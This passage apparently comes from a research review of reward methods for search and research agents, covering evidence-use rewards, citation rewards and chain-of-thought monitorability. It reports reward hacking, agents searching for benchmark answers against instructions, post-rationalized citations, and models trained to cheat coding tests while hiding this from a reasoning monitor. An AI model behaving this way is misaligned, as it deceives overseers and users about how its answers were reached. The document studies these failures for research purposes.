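The evidence-sensitive reward measures a change in the verdict but not in the answer, so the agent could write "yes", cite the biography, and then answer from memory without the test detecting it.

The replacement text also makes the test easy. The model can lower its verdict just by noticing that a passage about bread-making isn't about Varnholt, without looking for her birthplace. A harder test would keep the biography and delete the sentence about Halmby. An agent that had read the page for the fact it needed should then change its verdict, while one that had only checked the topic would still write "yes".

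Off-topic text may work better for training because it contrasts more strongly with the retrieved documents. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards each search step by comparing the retrieved documents with substitutes, tested several kinds of substitute. Random documents gave an average score of 0.430, low-ranked results for the same query gave 0.414, and removing the documents altogether gave 0.403. The paper attributes the lower score for low-ranked results to their overlap in topic with the real documents. But these scores measure the agent's accuracy, so they don't show which substitute makes it depend most on the relevant facts.

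The test after a "no" has a different drawback, because it rewards the model for becoming more confident when shown a planted passage that is plausible but may be false. The verdict is only supposed to cover usefulness, so an agent could call a passage useful and still check it elsewhere. But *EchoSpec* found that Search-R1 already defers too readily to repeated claims, so rewarding this added confidence is still risky.

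Ma and colleagues don't measure how often the trained agent's answers depend on its sources. Based on their definition of tool-call hacking, they could have changed a fact in the tool's response and checked whether the answer changed, and they had 3,197 test questions on which to try this. The only direct evidence is the single printed example with the word "content". Proof-of-Use may well reduce tool-call hacking, but its results don't establish by how much.

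### Rewards that use causal tests

The most direct reward would come from deleting documents and replaying the run, as in *Bridge Evidence*, but that study needed about 23 replays per question. Using this as a training reward would take a lot of compute, since an update based on 512 runs, a typical number in this field, would need nearly 12,000 replays. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) also compares alternative branches of a run to see whether a decision changed the outcome, and focuses on cases where only some of the branches have a known result.

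Other methods look for a cheaper signal. Guo and colleagues use the attention test described earlier, which compares how probable the model's next step is with the new passages visible and with them masked. Their reward, for a next step of $m$ tokens, is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\big[\log p(\text{next step} \mid \text{visible}) - \log p(\text{next step} \mid \text{masked})\big]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the passages and −0.9 without them, the reward is 0.4, so the passages made each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. Training combines this reward with one for the final answer. The extra calculation lengthened each training step by only 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

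Unlike a judge's score, this reward comes from an intervention on the model. It covers thoughts and queries but not the final answer. In principle, the agent can also earn it just by copying, because a thought that repeats a sentence from the biography is far more probable when the biography is visible, whether or not the sentence affects what the agent does next.

The reward also does not distinguish good evidence from bad, as the ablation for the 7-billion-parameter model shows. The middle columns give the percentage of runs in which the reasoning relied on passages that supported the reference answer, and the percentage in which it relied on irrelevant or misleading passages.

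| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

When the agent was rewarded only for responding to evidence, it responded to all kinds of evidence. Adding the answer reward made it more selective, presumably because following irrelevant passages leads to wrong answers.

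The F1 column makes the evidence reward look better than it is. The answer-only scores are identical on every dataset to those listed for Search-R1, but elsewhere in the paper, the same starting model trained with plain GRPO reaches 0.429. Compared with that baseline, the evidence reward alone brings no gain, and combining it with the answer reward brings about 7.5 points instead of 13.

To test the result, Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read each trajectory and classify it as evidence-driven or prior-driven. With their method, 41.9% of runs were evidence-driven, compared with 29.9% for IGPO, a method that rewards each step for making the correct answer more probable. Among runs with correct answers, the shares were 70.2% and 59.4%. Unlike the training signal, this test is not causal, because the judge reads only the text. The judge's instructions also don't clearly separate the two categories,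 since evidence that helps "verify" an answer counts as evidence-driven, while evidence that "only confirms" a hypothesis counts as prior-driven.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to rewarding and measuring causal reliance. Their method, Search-G1, trains two small predictors that read the model's internal activations. One estimates the probability $b$ that the model could answer the question without searching. The other estimates the probability $d$ that its answer would change if someone deleted all the retrieved text. A correct answer then earns

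$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta c & \text{if the agent searched} \\ 1 + \mu b & \text{if it answered directly} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\mu$ are weights. Wrong answers always score less than correct ones.

This reward can distinguish the two runs that receive the same outcome reward. Suppose $b$ is 0.4 for the Varnholt question and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If $d$ is 0.9 for the agent that used the biography and 0.1 for the one that remembered, their bonuses are 0.27 and 0.03. Both agents searched twice, so their search penalties are equal. GRPO then enlarges the difference. If every attempt in a group is correct, only the bonuses distinguish them, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small gap into a full-sized advantage.

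The predictors learn from real interventions. Every 25 updates, the software takes 300 separate questions, has the current model answer them without a search, and deletes the retrieved text from its finished runs to see which answers change. Without this refreshing, the predictors get much worse as training continues. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the AUC of a reliance predictor that was never refreshed had fallen to about 0.6 by update 150 (0.5 is no better than guessing), while the refreshed predictors stayed near 0.9.

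Cheng and colleagues then gave the trained agents the fact-replacement test described earlier, which is a different intervention from the deletion used in training. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, including those for a version in which GPT-5 read each finished run and scored how well the evidence supported it.

| Reward | Exact match, 3B | Kept original answer, 3B | Exact match, 7B | Kept original answer, 7B | Searches per question, 7B |
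|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.352 | 4.9% | 0.417 | 4.6% | 3.09 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.402 | 3.8% | 0.470 | 3.3% | 2.98 |
| Search-G1 | 0.453 | 3.4% | 0.512 | 2.8% | 1.86 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA at the larger size, the share of answers that stayed the same averaged 5.0% for Search-R1 and 2.6% for Search-G1 over four training runs. There was little room for improvement, because Search-R1 already changed its answer at least 95% of the time. The experiments used short factual questions and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they don't show whether the same reward would work for long cited reports.

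The GPT-5 row is also relevant to VERITAS. A judge that only read the text produced most of the same gain in causal reliance, which suggests that rewarding textual consistency can also strengthen the causal link. When people checked 600 of the same questions, they found that Search-G1 gave correct answers supported by evidence in 36.0% of cases and the GPT-5 version in 35.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Search-G1's advantages are that it doesn't need a large judge during training and that it searches less.

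## Rewarding citations in the final answer

A citation reward scores the finished answer and its cited sources, the parts a user can see and check. It brings the citation check used in evaluation into training, so an attempt gets a higher reward when its sources support its claims.

### Turning a question into a checklist

Hard training questions often describe the answer through a chain of clues. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) proposed using these clues as a checklist, in a method called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). Before training, a language model rewrites each question as a list of simple statements, or rubrics, with placeholders for whatever the agent has to identify.

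Suppose the question is "The architect of a library that opened in 1931 had her first office in Korsund. Where was she born?" The list might be:

1. Library L opened in 1931.
2. Architect A designed library L.
3. Architect A opened her first office in Korsund.
4. Architect A was born in town T.

A judge model then applies three checks to the agent's final response.

- *Names.* A statement stays on the list only if the response names everything that its placeholders stand for.
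- *Support.* The software collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement with the names filled in.
- *Connection.* A supported statement counts only if a chain of supported statements links it to the final answer.

The score is the share of the original statements that pass all three checks. If the agent answers "Halmby", names Edda Varnholt and cites her biography but never names the library, statements 1 and 2 fail the first check. The biography supports the other two, so the score is 0.5.

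The agent could try to earn credit for statement 1 by naming any library that opened in 1931 and citing a page about it. The connection check blocks this because, without support for statement 2, nothing links that library to Varnholt.

CaRR is looser than a sentence-by-sentence citation check in that its judge compares each statement with all the cited pages together, so a page can support a statement even if it is cited in a different sentence.

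### Adding the score only to correct attempts

The training method, C-GRPO, combines this score with the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, o\, s$$

Here $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the attempt's rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in its group. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3. If the best attempt in the group satisfies every statement in the rubric, a correct answer that also satisfies every statement gets a reward of 1, one that satisfies half of them gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0.

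Suppose one attempt scores 1, one scores 0.85 and two are wrong. Their advantages are +1.15, +0.83 and −0.99 for each wrong one. Training therefore still reinforces the attempt that never identified the library, though less strongly than the complete one. If all four attempts are correct and three of them satisfy the full list, the incomplete attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. The extra score matters most on questions the agent already answers reliably, where an outcome reward alone would provide no training signal.

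### Accuracy and shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 832 example trajectories, then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions that another group had built from chains of linked facts with deliberately obscured clues. Attempts that exceeded 64,000 tokens received no reward.

The table gives accuracy on four test sets: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, another set of search questions called xbench-DeepSearch, and the text-only tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Each cell shows accuracy with a 64,000-token limit, then with a 128,000-token limit.

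| Test set and model size | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, 4B | 7.7 / 14.1 | 12.9 / 14.7 | 13.9 / 17.5 |
| BrowseComp, 30B | 12.2 / 20.5 | 16.0 / 18.9 | 17.9 / 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, 4B | 10.1 / 16.6 | 16.6 / 17.5 | 18.2 / 24.7 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, 30B | 15.8 / 24.7 | 24.1 / 26.1 | 26.0 / 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, 4B | 34.0 / 44.3 | 41.0 / 41.3 | 50.3 / 54.0 |
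| xbench-DeepSearch, 30B | 43.0 / 54.3 | 51.3 / 52.0 | 55.3 / 57.7 |
| GAIA, 4B | 39.5 / 46.0 | 40.5 / 41.1 | 48.9 / 50.2 |
| GAIA, 30B | 46.0 / 50.8 | 51.1 / 51.1 | 53.7 / 56.3 |

C-GRPO beat outcome-only training in every comparison. With a 64,000-token limit, its average lead was 5.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. With a 128,000-token limit, the leads were 8.0 and 6.0 points. Outcome-only training helped at the shorter limit, but at the longer one it left both models slightly less accurate on average than before reinforcement learning.

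Zhang and colleagues blame shortcuts taken by the agent trained only on outcomes. In their case studies, it tends to find an answer that fits the last few clues without thoroughly checking the others. Both agents made fewer tool calls early in training, as they learned to stay within the limit. The outcome-only agent's calls then rose slightly before falling again, while the C-GRPO agent's kept rising.

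They also counted how many statements the final responses satisfied on BrowseComp questions that all the larger agents solved within 64,000 tokens. The questions had 10.1 statements on average, of which the responses satisfied 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome-only training and 5.2 after C-GRPO.

This fits the shortcut explanation, but the count covers only the final response, so an agent that checked a clue without mentioning it scores the same as one that skipped it. C-GRPO also trains directly on this score, so some improvement is unsurprising. Even its agent documented only about half the statements. The tool calls are better evidence that the agents behaved differently, although extra searches don't show that an agent used what it found.

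Removing parts of the method from the smaller model gives the following averages over the four test sets, at 128,000 tokens.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| No name check | 34.3% |
| No connection check | 31.9% |
| Rubric score added to wrong answers too | 27.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 28.7% |

Without the connection check, the agents learned to satisfy isolated statements with people or things unrelated to their answer. This was reward hacking, and accuracy also fell.

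Rewarding wrong answers did even more damage. Few attempts are correct early in training, so a wrong attempt with good citations can get a positive advantage. Proof-of-Use also gives wrong answers part of its reward, so it has the same risk.

No version drops only the citation requirement, so the gains may come mostly from having to address every clue, which would be useful even without citations.

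The judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 statements. The names and statements came from ten trajectories generated before reinforcement learning, so, as with VERITAS, the agreement rates don't measure how well the judge evaluates an agent that has learned to satisfy it.

### Claim-by-claim rewards for reports

CaRR relies on a question with explicit clues and a known answer, but a request for a research report usually has neither. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such requests, using a method that first appeared in November 2025. The main reward comes from rubrics that describe what a good report should contain. A language model compares the agent's attempts during training and adds new rubrics. Smaller rewards cover format, the number of searches, and citations.

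To compute the citation reward, the software extracts the report's claims, along with the identifiers of the retrieved snippets that each one cites. It then calculates two scores. The first is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent really retrieved. The second comes from a judge, which grades each claim in one of two ways:

- If the claim has a citation, the judge grades the source's support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and its relevance as 1 or 0.
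- If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Support is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and relevance is 1 in both cases.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another 8-billion-parameter model. They set out the score for one claim as the harmonic mean of support $r$ and relevance $p$:

$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

Here is how it works for an invented report in which Varnholt's biography mentions her first office but not the year it opened.

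| Claim | Source cited | Support | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was born in Halmby | Biography | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She opened her first office in Korsund in 1928 | Biography | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| She won a national prize | None, but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The next section describes her buildings | None, and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is 0.67. DR Tulu's citation reward is 0.6 times this mean plus 0.4 times the share of identifiers that are valid. If all its identifiers are valid, the report gets 0.80.

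The relevance grade has very little effect on the score in this formula. A source that gives no support makes the score 0 regardless of its relevance, and a source that gives some support is almost certain to be relevant. The judge also sees all the sources for a claim together, so citing a page about Korsund's harbour alongside the biography doesn't lower the score.

*Dr.Credit*, published in September 2026, deals with this by replacing relevance with the share of cited sources that individually support the claim. The biography and the harbour page together would then score 0.67 instead of 1. But this can penalise legitimate synthesis, because a claim that combines facts from two pages could score 0 if neither page supports it alone, even though together they support it fully.

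### How much the citations count

For DeepRubric, Zhu and colleagues give citations a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, compared with 0.5 for the rubrics, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for searching. In *Dr.Credit*, citations have a weight of 0.15 and the rubrics 0.70, with 0.05 each for format, the number of searches and length. In both methods, only 60% of the citation reward depends on the judge's grades of whether sources support the claims, which amounts to 0.12 of the total reward in DeepRubric and 0.09 in Dr.Credit.

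A small weight can still have a noticeable effect, because GRPO compares attempts at the same question. Suppose one Dr.Credit report scores 5 percentage points higher on the rubrics, and another scores 40 points higher on claim support. The first advantage adds 0.035 to the reward and the second adds 0.036, so the two reports receive almost equal rewards. If the agent's attempts have similar content but very different citations, the differences in citations can determine which attempts training reinforces.

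Only DR Tulu tests the effect of the citation reward in isolation. Shao and colleagues split a single training run into two branches, one with the reward and one without, and found comparable performance. They conclude that the rubrics produced the gains. In their main run, they used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps.

The model's citations improved a great deal during training. On AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature, Zhu and colleagues report that DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 before reinforcement learning to 90.6 after 1,000 steps, then fell slightly to 88.6 after 1,900. Recall at the same points was 51.6, 76.1 and 73.7. Most of the improvement seems to have lasted well after the citation reward ended, either because the model kept the habit or because the rubrics still gave credit for well-cited reports.

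The branching experiment doesn't establish whether the citation reward caused that improvement. Both branches keep whatever the model learned before they split, and they can perform similarly overall but still differ in their citations.

DeepRubric's citation precision rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 over 140 training steps, but its ablations vary the rubrics and keep the citation reward in place. The ablations in *Dr.Credit* vary the credit for intermediate steps. It remains unclear how much the citation rewards affect any of these agents' citations.

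### Finding a source that fits

An agent that writes "Halmby" from memory and then finds the biography to cite scores 1 for the claim, the same score as an agent that took the answer from the biography. CaRR also gives full marks in this case if the agent names the library and cites pages for the other statements.

The reward may even encourage post-rationalization, because an agent can raise the score of a remembered claim from 0 to 1 by attaching a source that supports it. The citation still helps the user, who can check the claim, and looking for a source will sometimes show the agent that it remembered wrongly.

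But the reward gives the agent little reason to consider a page that contradicts its claim. In all four methods, the citation check uses only the sources the agent chose to cite. Suppose the agent finds Halmby in the biography and Korsund in a parish register. A report that cites the biography but not the register gets full marks for the claim. With CaRR, the reference answer partly protects against choosing the wrong page. A report has no reference answer, so the protection depends on whether a rubric covers the disputed fact. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the harms that research agents such as theirs could amplify.

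*Dr.Credit* also rewards intermediate research steps. When the agent opens a page, a judge estimates how much new support the page adds for each rubric, and gives a credit of 0, 0.2 or 0.5. Removing this credit lowered the average score across three benchmarks by 3.5 points. However, the agent earns the credit when it opens the page, whether or not the page affects the report.

None of these four papers edits cited pages in its main experiments to test whether an agent's claims depend on them, and the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested had never received a citation reward. Such a reward could make an agent rely more on its sources or just make it better at finding pages that match its claims, and the published scores would look much the same in either case.

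### Raising the score without better grounding

Small edits to the four-claim report show what the formula favours.

| Change to the report | Mean claim score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Remove the year from the claim about the office | 0.75 |
| Add four sentences that need no source | 0.83 |
| Delete the claim about the prize | 0.89 |
| Cite a page that fully supports the claim about the prize | 0.92 |

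Deleting an unsupported claim scores nearly as well as finding a source for it and takes far less work. Deletion is sometimes the right choice, but the formula rewards it equally when the claim is true, important and merely hard to source. The added sentences raise the mean score without changing the evidence.

Chaganti's repair experiment showed what finished briefs can lose when claims are deleted, but none of the four training papers reports that its agent learned to delete claims. In *Dr.Credit*, the average report grew to between 4,500 and 5,000 tokens during training, so the agents didn't learn to protect their citation scores by writing very little. The small length reward and the much larger rubric reward both discourage that strategy, although a longer report can still be vague.

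Rubrics discourage vagueness best when they require a specific fact. In DR Tulu, 56% of the initial rubrics and 52% of those added during training required one, compared with 22% of rubrics that a model wrote without searching. A report can still be vague about anything the rubrics don't cover.

Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The original report scored higher than the altered one in 93.9% of pairs. The changes made details false rather than removing or blurring them, so the test doesn't show whether a vaguer report would score lower.

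Agents can also score well by copying retrieved text word for word. Shao and colleagues mention agents doing this to raise citation precision, as an example of reward hacking that their evolving rubrics can detect and suppress, but they don't say how often it occurred. The DeepRubric judge may encourage copying, because its instructions describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the matching part of the source. A copied sentence is well supported, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the source or weighed it against others.

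Some safeguards target potential tricks that the papers don't report any agent using. CaRR considers at most 20 cited web addresses, so that an agent can't gain by citing huge numbers of pages. DeepRubric lowers the score for citations attached to only a few words or characters. It also gives a small bonus for spreading citations through the report and for citing up to six different sources. This gives the agent an incentive to cite six sources in a short report that needs only two, because doing so can raise the score slightly.

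## Why transparency is a training goal, and whether to reward the reasoning itself

Developers who reward citations and evidence use have three aims. They want readers to be able to check a report, which requires correct citations. They want overseers to notice when an agent misbehaves, which requires monitorable reasoning. They also want agents to answer more accurately, which they hope will come from relying on evidence. Because these properties differ, a reward can serve one aim without helping the others.

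### Checking the report

Readers most need to check a report when they may act on it. In a June 2026 post on a Princeton University blog, Jung described SciConBench, a benchmark that pairs about 9,110 scientific questions with conclusions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess the medical evidence. An agent searches the web and writes a paragraph. The evaluation then splits the paragraph into single facts and compares them with the experts' conclusion.

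Jung's team also tested products that people already use. OpenEvidence, a tool marketed to doctors, contradicted the Cochrane review at least once in 50.8% of its conclusions. The figure was 56.3% for Google's AI Overviews and 59.0% for its AI Mode. This is a strict measure, but a single wrong claim about a treatment can cause harm.

Shao and colleagues try to make such errors easier to find through the instructions they give their agent, DR Tulu. The agent must support every non-trivial claim, put the citation marker around the exact words of the claim, and cite only snippets that a search returned. A reader can then see which words each source is meant to support, which is often unclear when a citation comes at the end of a passage.

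Citations don't show what a report leaves out. OpenEvidence covered only about half the facts in the expert conclusions. A reader who opened every cited page would still need the rest of the trajectory to learn of a study that the agent had found and ignored.

### Detecting misbehaviour

While running SciConBench, Jung's team saw in the logs that agents were looking for the benchmark's answers in the Cochrane reviews, against their instructions. The team then blocked those reviews and other pages that could reveal the answers. Scores consistently dropped, and the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached an F1 of only 0.337 out of 1. Without the logs, the team might have mistaken the earlier scores for skill at weighing evidence.

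Jung connects this behaviour with evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and looks for the answers. The agents disobeyed an instruction, but that doesn't prove they knew they were taking a test, because a careful medical researcher would also look for Cochrane reviews. Jung doesn't say how often the agents did this, or whether they mentioned their plan in their thoughts or revealed it only through their searches.

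If the agent's searches revealed the misbehavior, an overseer could have caught it without reading the agent's reasoning. An agent can't easily disguise a query, because the query has to be clear enough for the search engine to return relevant results. The reasoning matters more when an action has several possible explanations. For example, an agent might open a forbidden page by accident or on purpose.

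Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give an example from outside the field of research agents. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in the Hugging Face hacking incident of July 2026 if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement, but it shows why developers want to keep reasoning readable.

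### Whether grounded reasoning makes agents more accurate

Zhou and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes answers more accurate. The best version of their method, VERITAS, beat Search-R1 by 1.6 percentage points on average.

They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the gain was consistent across datasets. VERITAS did better than Search-R1 on all seven, which would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time if neither model had an advantage. This is good evidence that the trained VERITAS model is better than the trained Search-R1 model, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the gain, because another training run of Search-R1 might have produced a better model.

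The same results include a version of Search-R1 with a format reward, which was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version even though its thoughts followed the evidence far less often. Against this version, the gain from VERITAS shrinks to about 1 point, and nearly half of that comes from Bamboogle, where the difference is about four questions out of 125. In their list of contributions, Zhou and colleagues claim more modestly that VERITAS maintains "comparable" accuracy, which fits the figures better.

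Other methods have larger reported gains, but these are hard to attribute to grounding. Zhang and colleagues report that their citation-aware reward also helps with open-ended research tasks, but the reward requires the agent to address every clue as well as cite sources. Search-G1, which rewards causal reliance on retrieved text, raised the larger model's accuracy on Natural Questions by 9.5 points. But the share of answers that stayed the same when researchers changed the key fact fell by less than 2 points, so greater reliance probably explains little of the gain.

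These results suggest that developers can reward grounded reasoning without losing accuracy, but they don't establish that grounding causes the agents' higher accuracy.

### The case against grading reasoning

Ma and colleagues argue that training should explicitly reward agents for using evidence, because an agent can succeed at its task without doing so. Zhou and colleagues expect richer checks on reasoning to become more valuable as the gains from rewarding only the answer level off.

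Critics reply that grading reasoning teaches the model to write reasoning that scores well. A model trained against a monitor may learn to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave, a risk for which Baker and colleagues (2025) are usually cited. In May 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog published a study of the effects of accidentally grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. The word "accidentally" suggests that the company considers such grading a mistake.

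The invented question about Edda Varnholt shows how this could happen in a research agent. Suppose the agent remembers that she was born in Halmby and then finds her biography. It could write either of these thoughts:

- "I remember that Varnholt was from Halmby, and this page will do as a source."
- "The biography gives Halmby as her birthplace."

The first is the more honest account of how the agent got its answer. But a judge that checks whether thoughts use the retrieved passages is more likely to give a high score to the second. Training could therefore remove the one sentence that would have shown an overseer that the agent relied on memory, while raising the score for faithful reasoning. Zhou and colleagues don't test for this.

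The risk depends on whether the two rewards conflict. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that found obfuscated reasoning when the reward for reasoning conflicted with the reward for output. If the agent doesn't know Varnholt's birthplace, reading the biography is the best way to earn both rewards. If it already knows, it can earn the answer reward from memory, and it has an incentive to claim that it read the answer.

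### Which rewards the objection reaches

The objection applies most directly to methods that grade thoughts.

| Method | Text that the reward covers | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Thoughts, compared with the retrieved passages and the final answer | Yes |
| Proof-of-Use | Declarations inside thoughts, and the final answer with its cited evidence | Partly |
| CaRR | The final answer, with text from the pages it cites | Not directly |
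| DR Tulu | The final report, with the snippets it cites | Not directly |

The only part of a thought that graders read in Proof-of-Use is the opening declaration about whether the last tool response helped. These declarations account for two of the three equally weighted parts of the reward.

One of those parts, the evidence-sensitive reward, is hard to earn with a stock phrase, because an agent that declares every page helpful gains nothing from it. But the reward also discourages some honest declarations. If the agent writes "no" because it already had the answer, it cites nothing, so the judge has no evidence to support the answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn to game a monitor of their reasoning, and they present combined rewards for process and outcome as the field's response.

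### Small weights and late introduction

The process rewards in VERITAS are small, with only 0.05 for using the retrieved passages compared with 1 for a correct answer. The small weight protects accuracy better than it protects honesty, because even 0.05 was enough to change what the agent wrote, raising the information-think score by about 9 points on average. If the judge gives higher scores to thoughts that conceal the use of memory, the same weight could encourage those as well.

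The protection also depends on the training algorithm. Zhou and colleagues used PPO, Search-R1's default algorithm, which doesn't rescale the scores within each question's group of attempts. GRPO does, so when every attempt in a group is correct, the extra 0.05 could have as much influence as a correct answer normally does.

VERITAS also introduces the process rewards late, so the agent has time to learn to search before the judge's scores affect its reward. The delay doesn't change which thoughts the judge scores highly, so it can limit the problem only by giving the agent less time to adapt to the judge.

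### Grading only the output

CaRR and DR Tulu avoid the direct objection by not grading the thoughts. However, the same model writes the thoughts and the answer, and Yan and Hewitt show that a faulty reward for the output can leave the model's reasoning uninformative.

They trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano on three tasks. For each task, one copy of the model received a reward that matched the instructions and another received a reward for doing something else:

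- *Length.* The instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward paid for exceeding it.
- *Judging.* The model compared two responses that people had rated equally, and the faulty reward paid for preferring the one from Gemini.
- *Coding.* The instructions asked for a correct program, but the faulty reward paid for passing some of the tests and failing others.

Neither reward depended on the reasoning. After training, the copies trained with the faulty reward produced the unwanted output in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A GPT-5.6 monitor with access to the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the unwanted outputs. On the length task, a model could write about staying within the limit and then produce a response three times as long.

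A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful clues, such as a draft of the faulty program. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to check.

The evidence that monitorability stayed low is clearer than the evidence that it declined, although the paper's title describes it as degrading. Models rarely produced the unwanted output before they learned it, so there was little for a monitor to detect at the start. The study does show that a model's reasoning can fail to reveal what the model has learned, even when graders don't see that reasoning.

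The result didn't depend on an explicit contradiction between the reward and the instructions either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the length task but still rewarded long responses, the average monitorability score was about the same (0.19 rather than 0.21). This makes the result more relevant to citation rewards, under which an agent can score higher by deleting an important claim that is hard to source. The agent might learn to do this while still discussing thoroughness in its reasoning. No one appears to have tested this in a research agent.

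### Teaching a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more revealing without telling the model what was wrong with the reward:

1. They collected outputs and scores from throughout the first training run.
2. A language model compared the outputs and wrote eight guesses about what the reward favoured.
3. They kept the guess that, when added to the instructions, most increased the reward of the untrained model.
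4. They trained a new copy, showing it this description in half of its attempts but removing the description when they updated the model.

The table shows results averaged over the copies with the faulty reward. The monitorability scores use the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, whose best possible score is 1.

| Task | Unwanted output, ordinary training | Monitorability | Unwanted output, with description | Monitorability |
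|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 0.21 | 78% | 0.47 |
| Judging | 98% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Coding | 62% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.25 |

The monitor flagged 85% of the unwanted outputs, up from 18%. The models mostly continued to misbehave, but they were much more likely to write about it. In coding, for example, one wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution.

The coding score rose little because a program that failed every test didn't count as an unwanted output, even if the model had tried to cheat. When the monitor only had to identify which reward a model had trained on, the average coding score rose from 0.17 to 0.82.

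The method also led the monitor to flag some models that were doing what their developers wanted. This happened on the judging task, where the description of the correct reward included an instruction to treat the responses as nearly equal regardless of their quality.

Yan and Hewitt gave the new reasoning to an untrained model to test whether it affected outputs. In coding, the new reasoning raised the rate of unwanted outputs by 28 percentage points more than the old reasoning did. On the length task, old and new reasoning had almost the same effect, because a long list of topics also leads to a long response. Reasoning can therefore lead to an output without making the reason for it obvious.

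### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train the reasoning text itself but don't use a grader that reads it. They reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives to the output of attempt $i$ after reading the reasoning from attempt $j$ at the same question. If that output is $L_i$ tokens long, the reward for attempt $i$ is

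$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of $p_{ij}$ over all the attempts, including attempt $i$ itself. Suppose one of four attempts answers "Halmby", treated here as a single token. The model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 after the attempt's own reasoning and 0.3 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.45, so the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If every attempt's reasoning led to "Halmby" with probability 0.9, the reward would be 0.

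The model could earn this reward by inventing a code in which ordinary words stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise changes in the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate training on the least informative attempts.

In one experiment, they first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat on programming problems and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. Cheating meant passing the tests the model could see but failing others. They then applied their method to this model.

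| Training | Cheating answers | Correct answers | Cheating answers flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model changing its behaviour, since the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the remaining cheating. Without the constraint, the model cheated less but usually failed the problem anyway.

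In another experiment, they trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly and then tried to restore what it had stopped writing. An LLM judge rated whether the reasoning was readable and complete on a scale from 0 to 4. On the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond, shorter reasoning lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

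The losses were small, and the last two results don't fit the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability. Anwar and colleagues also report that the method helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning hadn't first been degraded.

This reward avoids teaching a model to please a particular judge, but it wouldn't solve the problem of answers from memory. "The biography gives Halmby" predicts the answer "Halmby" equally well whether the agent learned the birthplace from the page or already knew it. Training would still need some test of whether the agent relied on the page.

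### Training for shorter reasoning

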